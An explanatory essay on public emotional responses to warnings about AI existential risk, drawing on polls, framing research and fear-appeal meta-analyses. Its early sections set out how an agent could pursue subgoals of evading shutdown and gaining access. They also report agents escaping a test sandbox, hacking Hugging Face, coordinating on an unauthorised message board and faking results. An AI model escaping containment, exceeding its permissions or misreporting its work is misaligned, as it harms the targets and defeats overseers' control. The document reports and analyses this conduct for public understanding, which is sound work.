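# How the public responds emotionally to warnings about advanced AI, and what popular science communication does to that response

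## What the public is being warned about, and what counts as an emotional response

Since 2023, a growing number of AI researchers and company executives have told the public that future AI systems could escape human control, and that humanity might not survive if they did. The warnings concern superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. The danger is an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

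Psychologists, pollsters and scholars of science communication have only begun to study how warnings about advanced AI affect a lay audience (people with no professional or long-standing involvement in the subject). This is a separate question from whether the warnings are correct. Some of the useful evidence is older than the AI debate and comes from cases such as the astronomer Carl Sagan's campaign in the 1980s to tell the public that a nuclear war could darken and chill the planet.

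### Why some researchers expect a loss of control

The argument runs in steps, and a person can reject any of them.

The warnings begin with how developers make advanced AI. Developers train an AI model rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on tasks the developers chose. The developers can then test what the model does, but they can only partly tell from the numbers why it does it. Developers have also begun to let models act. While a chatbot stops after it answers, an agent is a model that someone has connected to tools, such as a web browser, and left to work through a long task alone.

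Such an agent could pursue a goal that harms people, where "goal" means an outcome that the system's behaviour steadily tends to produce. It would not need feelings or malice to do so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has described four ways this could happen, which the German broadcaster DW summarised for general readers in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A malicious person could give the agent a harmful goal. Its developers could specify a harmless goal badly. The agent could adopt a subgoal that helps with its assigned task but has effects nobody would accept. In the more distant future, something like natural selection could favour systems that protect themselves.

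Arguments about losing control of AI depend largely on subgoals. Almost any long task goes better with more computing power and more access, and it fails if someone switches the system off. So an agent that is very good at finishing its task might evade its operators even though nobody asked it to. People could presumably stop the agent if they were still better than it at hacking, planning and persuasion, but they might not be able to stop a superintelligence.

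Speed makes this worse, and AI development could speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build the next one. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already delegates a growing share of its development work to AI agents, but that no AI system has yet developed a successor entirely by itself. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argue that even a system that does what people intend could be beyond human control if it is far enough beyond human understanding.

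Many informed people doubt some or all of this. According to Outlook India's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a risk if future systems can evade monitoring, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but holds that current systems lack these abilities at the level required. That judgement predates the incidents of summer 2026. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the likelihood depends on the choices people make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the right choices could make the risks very small.

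### How the warnings reached the public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. An earlier open letter, signed by Bengio and Elon Musk, had asked for a pause on building larger systems. DW pointed out that the May statement did not say what should be done or who should do it.

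Two works made the case at length in 2025: the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and *AI 2027*, an imagined history of the next few years by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Amodei followed with a 20,000-word essay in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

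Until July 2026, lay readers encountered the danger mostly as a forecast. That month, OpenAI admitted that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early reports described a single agent. Cameron (2026) wrote in *Scientific American* that the agent "went rogue" and "ran amok" (*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). But in August, the research organisation METR reported in an independent review that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, Washington Examiner, 2026). METR had by then recorded 44 cases in which the agents of large AI companies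 did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or produced fake results (*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, The Decoder).

People who accept these facts can still describe them in ways that leave very different impressions. *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*, by Henrys, quotes both the security executive Katie Moussouris, who compared the models to octopus escape artists, and the engineer Matt Suiche, who said his company's agents already got similar results without the latest models. Framing is the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) studied framing in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and in 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the main disputes it found was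 over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind. The phrase "went rogue" describes the models as something like minds. I expect people would be less frightened by "the company failed to secure its test", which treats the models as tools, though the study did not measure fear.

The calls to slow down came from inside the industry. In late July, staff at the largest AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to slow development so that safety measures could catch up (ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman agreed within hours. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack and the first signs of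 recursive self-improvement, and he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination.

The warnings have continued since. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and Altman and Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law on the matter, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios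 article.

An alarmed listener in December 2026 hears conflicting messages. Amodei wants to slow AI development but thinks a pause is undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta finds it "surprising" that AI developers talk so much about doom. The messengers also have money at stake. Anthropic first sold shares to the public two weeks before Amodei's November essay, and its share price rose by more than 10 per cent on the day he published it, so a listener may reasonably wonder whether the essay was meant to warn the public or to promote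 the company.

### Informing people and talking with them

Two models of science communication underlie most efforts to spread such warnings. In the knowledge-gap model, which scholars usually call the deficit model, the public lacks facts that experts have. Experts are meant to supply those facts, and people who understand them should come to judge the danger roughly as experts do. In the dialogue model, lay people bring values, questions and local knowledge that experts lack, so communication has to go both ways, and experts may change their minds too.

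Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, justified the 2023 statement as a way to fill a gap in public knowledge. The public "deserves to know what the stakes are", he told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. But the statement added little to that knowledge, because it told readers that eminent people were worried without explaining why. The organisers also said they hoped to "open up discussion", which sounds closer to dialogue, but a signed sentence gives lay readers no way to reply.

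Company leaders now use the language of dialogue too. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become. Neither passage describes how the public would take part.

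Real events tend to mix the models. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after. The format was a conversation, but the surveys measured only whether the audience's views had changed.

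Someone who holds the knowledge-gap model will tend to take public calm as a sign that the message has not got through. On the dialogue model, the calm might be a considered position, so it makes sense to ask people why they are calm.

### Four things that reports often merge

To understand how the public responds to warnings about advanced AI, we have to separate four things. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe a danger is. Emotion is how the danger makes the person feel. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about or name unprompted. Willingness to act is what a person is prepared to do about the danger, which may differ from what they later do.

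Take an invented respondent, Ruth, who is 52 and runs the office of a primary school.

| What the question measures | Question | Ruth's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk perception | How likely is it that AI will end humanity or permanently take control from it? | About one in three |
| Emotion | How often in the past week did you feel afraid or uneasy about this? | Never |
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? | Rents |
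| Willingness to act | Would you sign a petition for limits on AI? | Yes |

A pollster who asked Ruth only one of these questions could accurately report her as alarmed, untroubled, indifferent or supportive, depending on the question. Suppose a friend sends her a video about superintelligence and she sleeps badly for three nights, but her estimate stays at one in three. The video has changed her emotion but not her risk perception. If she then decides that no petition could make a difference, she may refuse to sign even though she is more afraid than before. She has lost efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one can carry it out, alone or with others.

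Emotional responses to advanced AI include fear, dread and awe. Fear is an unpleasant response to a specific threat, and it can prompt action against that threat. Dread is heavier and lasts longer, and people feel it about threats that seem uncontrollable. Listeners may feel fear when a speaker presents disaster as avoidable, as Amodei does, and dread when a speaker presents it as nearly certain. Awe is the response to something so vast that it strains a person's existing understanding, and the same event can provoke awe in one person and alarm in another. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge of Anthropic wrote that Claude "began to leave me in awe" as he guided it through what he took to be a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Nobody had checked the proof when Giella wrote about it, and Outlook India described a narrower result that left the problem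 unsolved. Wang treated the same claim as a possible sign of an era for which humans are not prepared.

Published surveys rarely separate emotions from opinions, support for policies and willingness to act. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73 per cent of Americans polled by Reuters and Ipsos in September 2026 worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. "Worry" here could mean a feeling or a low opinion of AI companies. The pollsters asked separately whether slowing AI development would be a good thing, which measures support for a policy but gives little indication of what anyone would do to bring it about.

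Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience for a probability, their confidence in it, and their agreement with the 2023 statement, which they reused word for word as a survey question. They did not ask about emotion or action. Agreement with the statement doesn't measure salience, even though the statement contains the words "global priority", because the topic is already named in the question. Ruth would probably agree with it, and she would still name rents if a pollster asked her for the country's biggest problem.

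## What people say they feel: the opinion surveys

American pollsters ran at least seven national surveys on AI between early September and mid-October 2026, in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and the industry's own calls for a slowdown. They found a lot of worry, but whether a majority was worried depended on the question.

### Three quarters or one third

The highest figure for fear of extinction comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. Of those polled, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" (38 per cent very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat), and 25 per cent were not.

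Three other polls from 2026 covered the same outcome in different words. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a September poll of more than 2,000 adults by the news outlet Politico. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) gives results from a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos on 9–13 October. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) draws on a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June.

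| Poll | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in Landymore, September | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds say at least "moderate" |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% say "high" |
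| The Argument, May–June | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% say likely |

These results are consistent. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty may well be concerned about it, and may even call the chance moderate, but would probably not call it high or likely. In the October poll, more people gave a "high" rating to other risks than to extinction: AI hacking secure systems (73 per cent), the loss of many jobs (65 per cent) and people becoming unable to make decisions without AI (62 per cent).

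Landymore's headline has a different problem. The figures he reports are for risk perception, and none of them measures terror or any other emotion.

Even people who worry about AI harming humanity are mostly more concerned about humans misusing it than about AI acting on its own, which is the danger in the warnings. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order among 2,051 adults interviewed by YouGov on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac's choice is a little artificial, since Bengio includes human misuse among the ways people could lose control of AI.

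Opinion differs by party, though less than on many American issues. In the October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance.

Survey respondents agree most on questions that few people could reasonably answer any other way. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. According to Boston 25 News, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents were more divided on the speed of AI development, with 64 per cent calling it too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow.

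### Distrust of the people giving the warning

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent said "not so much", and only 3 per cent said they had a lot. Even so, just 26 per cent of respondents in Politico's poll called these leaders' warnings a marketing stunt.

People can distrust the leaders of AI companies and still believe their warnings. A listener who thinks these leaders are reckless has more reason to fear what they build, and may find an admission of danger credible because it seems to run against the speaker's interest. We can't tell from the polls how many people reason this way. Many people also distrust the politicians who might intervene. In the October poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI.

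That clearly reduces some people's sense of efficacy. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the *Terminator* films to an AP reporter, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." But 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Presumably many of them think such a rule would help, whatever they think of the people who would write it.

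### What has changed since 2023

To find out whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, pollsters have to ask comparable samples of people the same question at different dates. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, such data on AI is rare.

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That fell to 43 per cent of 1,989 adults in November 2023, in a second YouGov (2023) poll, and to 36 per cent of 1,110 around the start of December 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. Concern then rose, and YouGov (2025) found it higher than in March 2025.

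Concern about extinction fell by ten points in the twenty months that included the Center for AI Safety's statement, which is too much for sampling error to explain. I don't take this as proof that the warnings reassured anyone, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in April 2023 and people may have got used to it. But the fall is some evidence against the idea that repeating a warning is enough to increase concern.

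In 2026, YouGov found 41 per cent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This figure does not continue the earlier series because the survey asked a different question.

Quinnipiac University has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Its report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the results from April 2025 and from telephone interviews with 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026.

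| | More harm | More good | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The share expecting harm rose by 11 points in the first year. Seven of those points correspond to a fall in the number of people without an opinion, and only four to a fall in the number expecting good. In net terms, then, most of the change looks like undecided people making up their minds. Then the line went flat, despite the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from inside the industry. (The two-point drop is within the margin of error, which was 3.3 points in March.)

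The wording of Quinnipiac's question seems to me a better explanation for this than inattention. The Straits Times reported that 69 per cent of the 1,277 adults in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. But the attack did not touch most people's day-to-day lives, so a person could become much more afraid of losing control of AI and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March. It's also possible that the incidents confirmed what worried people already believed and left everyone else unmoved.

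Questions about society as a whole might show more change. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the series began in March, but sampling error alone could produce a rise of that size. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll for *The Economist*. Quinnipiac's steady results are good evidence that people's expectations for their own lives did not change over the summer, but weak evidence about their fear of extinction.

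Quinnipiac's March poll can't fill that gap, because it asked a different question from the September poll and so can't show whether concern has changed. In March, 80 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned "about AI", compared with 73 per cent in September. In both polls, 38 per cent said they were "very concerned". This may be a coincidence, or it may mean that a bit over a third of Americans are very concerned about AI and will say so about whatever AI danger a pollster names.

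Worry about work has risen more clearly, though even here people mostly expect the harm to fall on others. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, while the share of employed people concerned that it might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported a similar result from a Gallup poll, in which 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

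### Emotions by name

Few pollsters ask about any feeling more specific than concern. YouGov (2026) did so between 31 March and 2 April, asking 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. Of these, 54 per cent ticked "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical". These words express wariness, and a person could tick all three without feeling distressed.

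Chapman University in California surveys Americans about their fears every year, and in spring 2026 it questioned more than 1,200 people. *Czego boją się Amerykanie bardziej niż AI?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that 61.1 per cent feared corrupt officials, 51.9 per cent another world war, 51.9 per cent AI harming the political process, 51.8 per cent a loved one falling seriously ill, and 49.7 per cent AI hurting the economy. The margin of error is 3.79 points, so the order of the fears ranked third to tenth is uncertain.

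In Marketplace's interview *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the presenter Kimberly Adams asked whether AI was "climbing the ranks", but Chapman had never asked about AI before, so there was no earlier ranking for comparison. She also summed up the findings as "AI destroying the world", but the AI fears her colleague listed were about politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships. People who say they fear AI may not be thinking of superintelligence.

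Mixed feelings are harder still to capture. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), which reports Pew's survey of 22–28 June 2026, found that young adults' worry was still rising and their excitement was falling. Pew's question places the two feelings at opposite ends of one scale. Quinnipiac asked about them separately in March and found 80 per cent concerned and 35 per cent excited. These figures add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of Americans must have been both.

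In 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended interviews about AI with people in the United Kingdom, though the use of AI may have influenced the answers. Misuse, such as fraud, scams and deepfakes, was brought up by 32 per cent of interviewees, and YouGov counted it among the most emotionally charged topics. Talking about manipulated news and social media, one man from the North West, aged over 55, predicted that "It will all end in chaos".

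### High concern, low rank

The main evidence from several countries comes from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI risk and so has a stake in how people see it. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and that women and people on lower incomes worried more than others. It also reports that around 60 per cent of respondents, in this survey and in others, were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet Seismic's respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

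Trippenbach and colleagues call this ranking "unprompted", but they also describe it as AI's place on a list of problems. If respondents saw that list, it still prompted them to consider AI, though less strongly than a question about AI alone would. AI might have ranked even lower without a list.

Rankings from 2026 show the same gap. In January, the American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) placed AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to the public, though AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

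The Argument's poll is more informative because the same people answered both questions. Of the voters polled, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6 per cent listed AI among their two top issues. Since 25 per cent expected extinction but didn't list AI, only about 2 per cent did both. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, which is close to the 6 per cent among all voters, though rounding makes the estimate imprecise. Voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than voters in general to call it a top issue.

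The Argument concludes in its headline that these voters "don't care", which I think goes too far. Voters could pick only their top two issues, and someone can care a good deal about AI and still put rents and hospital bills ahead of it. People may also take "issue" to mean something that politicians are dealing with now. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, has a gentler explanation, which is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change that.

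A crisis can raise public concern about an issue. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's top problem, and GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46 per cent named terrorism in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By August 2026, less than 1 per cent did. The leading worries that month, just after the Hugging Face attack became public, were still the economy and the government.

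### Two questions from the same month

In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on their own life and on society. After weighting the answers to represent the population, it estimated that 28 per cent worried a fair amount or more and 72 per cent worried little or not at all.

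Rethink Priorities found much less worry than YouGov, even though it asked about every bad effect of AI, including lost jobs and scams, while YouGov asked only about extinction. The samples and answer scales differ, but the likelier reason is that YouGov's respondents could interpret "concerned" in different ways. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, they could answer based on at least three things: how probable extinction seemed, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they felt. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in three but never feels afraid would count as concerned in YouGov's poll and as untroubled in the other.

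Rethink Priorities also found that daily worry was more strongly associated with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction. Its researchers suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may dwell more on problems they could do something about. A high figure for concern about extinction is therefore a poor guide to how many people are upset.

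Many respondents may also have had no opinion until the pollster asked for one. Rethink Priorities calls such answers pseudo-opinions, and one sign of them is that small changes in wording produce large changes in the result. In its own survey, 48 per cent of respondents expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 9 per cent in a Monmouth University survey three months earlier. Monmouth offered fewer answer choices and described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of something hostile.

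The alternatives offered matter as much. The AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices on 10–11 June. A ban on more powerful AI was chosen by 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation, and by 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both cite the poll truthfully.

People also know less about AI than they think. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59 per cent of 5,154 adults surveyed in July said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 48 per cent of 12 statements about it correctly. Among daily users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49 per cent. This makes it hard to test whether informed people worry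 more, as the knowledge-gap model would suggest. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Chapman found that heavy users worry less, but neither result is strong evidence about people who understand AI.

Some respondents may also hide what they think. In the Rethink Priorities survey, only 9 per cent called extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, but respondents guessed on average that 18 per cent of other Americans would. Some may have hidden their view for fear of seeming unhinged, or people may overestimate how alarmed others are.

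Separate polls also don't show whether individuals keep their views. Quinnipiac questioned different people in March and September, so its unchanged result could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that many people became more worried while a similar number became less worried. Distinguishing these requires interviewing the same people again, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did with 1,241 American adults, first in February and March and then in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's admission made the attack on Hugging Face a national story.

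## Psychological theories of how people take frightening news

A quarter of the American voters in The Argument's poll expected AI to end humanity and still left it off their list of top issues. Several psychological theories could explain this. A listener may push a frightening thought away, or may feel little because the number of deaths is too large to imagine. Researchers developed these theories before the current AI debate to explain such things as reactions to health campaigns and the fear of nuclear power, so applying them to AI takes some care. A simpler explanation is that many respondents gave pseudo-opinions, meaning answers they made up when asked, and so had no real belief to deny or feel numb about.

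### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat to them. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why such messages sometimes fail.

In this model, a listener first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If the threat seems small or remote, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and then judges whether the proposed remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). According to HC3's *The Extended Parallel Processing Model*, a primer for health campaigners, the threat determines how motivated people are to act, and their confidence that they can reduce it determines what they do.

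When efficacy is high, the listener controls the danger by following the advice, but when it is low, she can't do much about the danger and controls her fear instead. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* describes controlling fear as denying the risk or distancing oneself from it emotionally. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts similar reactions identified by the psychologists Janis and Feshbach in 1953, who found that anxious listeners might stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or forget the message and play down the threat.

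Suppose that Ruth, the invented school office manager, watches a video that explains that a superintelligence would kill everyone, then ends. The threat is as severe as it could be, but her susceptibility depends on whether she thinks anyone will build such a system in her lifetime. If she doesn't, she gets on with her day. If she does, she is afraid and wants to know what to do, and the video offers no answer. According to *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), the model assumes that people in this situation judge their efficacy from past experience and existing beliefs. Ruth has never influenced a technology company, so she decides that the speaker is probably selling a book and skips the next video on the subject. The Minnesota truck driver who told a reporter that he could do nothing to control AI had already judged his own efficacy this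 way.

A second version adds an ending in which the speaker proposes a treaty against building superintelligence and asks viewers to write to their representatives. Ruth can write a letter, but it will only help if many other people write too, and the treaty will only help if rival governments sign it and inspectors can catch cheats. If Ruth believes these conditions will be met, the model predicts that she will write. If she thinks the treaty would work but that no government will sign it, she may be as avoidant as she was after the first version. Adding a remedy therefore doesn't guarantee action, because the audience has to believe in it. In *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, Ferrara, Roberto and Witte discuss extending the model to collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed together, which suits a treaty better than self-efficacy does.

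If the model is right, a more frightening message should increase action among people who believe in the remedy and increase avoidance among people who don't. To test this, researchers would have to measure avoidance directly, for instance by offering participants a second video and counting refusals, because most surveys don't distinguish people who do nothing out of indifference from people who do nothing out of denial.

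### What the experiments on fear appeals found

Several research teams have pooled these experiments in meta-analyses. These analyses usually report an effect as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A d of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

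*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) estimated the average effect of fear appeals from more experiments than any earlier meta-analysis. Bigsby and Albarracín later examined what the messages told people about the remedy.

| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | 248 samples from 127 articles | 158 comparisons from 84 manuscripts |
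| Participants | 27,372 | 19,736 |
| Outcomes | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Intentions and behaviour |
| Average effect (d) | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Effect with a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.35 (remedy works) |
| Effect without one | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Effect on environmental and social topics | 0.24 (13 samples) | 0.06 (11 comparisons) |

In both meta-analyses, frightening messages worked on average, and they worked better when they included reassurance about the remedy. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bigsby and Albarracín started from the earlier meta-analysis's list of studies and Albarracín worked on both papers.

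Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the idea that fear without a remedy generally drives people into denial. Single experiments can suggest otherwise. In one that urged people with bulimia to seek help, the frightening message did worse than the comparison when it made seeking help sound difficult (d = −0.60) and much better when it made it sound easy (d = 1.40), but each result comes from only 22 people.

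Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at messages that cast doubt on their own remedy, such as a warning that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. Witte's model predicts denial in such cases, but the average effect was positive, at 0.23. They advise caution because this result is based on only 17 comparisons.

A stricter test gave a result closer to Witte's prediction. Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). This is a fairer test of the model, because Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without efficacy statements across different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. However, the conclusion depends on very few studies.

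Kok has since argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, a claim that drew many published replies, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The two camps disagree less about practical advice. Albarracín also advised against relying on fear alone, and in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) she recommended teaching people the skills they need to change. The camps disagree about whether a frightening message with no remedy does a little good or none. Neither meta-analysis found that such a message did harm on average.

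Making a message more frightening may not make it more persuasive. In the 21 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, the two did about equally well (d = −0.05), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect either way. If this holds for AI, a speaker who replaces "a catastrophe" with "everyone dies" would gain little persuasive power.

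### From personal health to a shared danger

About 80 per cent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. For environmental and social topics, which are closer to AI risk, the effect was 0.06, so the average person who saw the frightening message did better than about 52 per cent of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for such topics, but the margin of error around it runs from 0.02 to 0.45, so the two results are compatible. Their analysis also counted attitudes, which are probably easier to change than behaviour.

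The remedies also differ. A patient who fears tetanus can get vaccinated this week and be protected whatever anyone else does, but no single person can protect herself from superintelligence.

Bigsby and Albarracín's most surprising finding is that telling people the remedy works made fear appeals more effective, but telling them they could carry it out added nothing. This may not hold for treaties, though it would help their advocates if it did, since they can explain why a treaty would work but can't honestly tell each listener that she could bring it about. Only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy on its own, and Bigsby and Albarracín point out that reassurance may have no effect on people who are already confident. Most people know they can get a vaccination, but far fewer believe they can influence a treaty.

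Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they asked for a single action (0.43) as when they asked for a repeated one (0.21). This suggests that a warning about AI would be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them in a campaign for years.

The experiments also provide little evidence about lasting emotion. In about four fifths of the samples with a recorded delay, researchers measured the outcome within a day of the message, but the public has now heard warnings about AI for more than three years. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, a theoretical essay on AI governance, argues that long exposure to an abstract risk can lead people towards stewardship, symbolic gestures or avoidance, but it offers no data on how often each happens.

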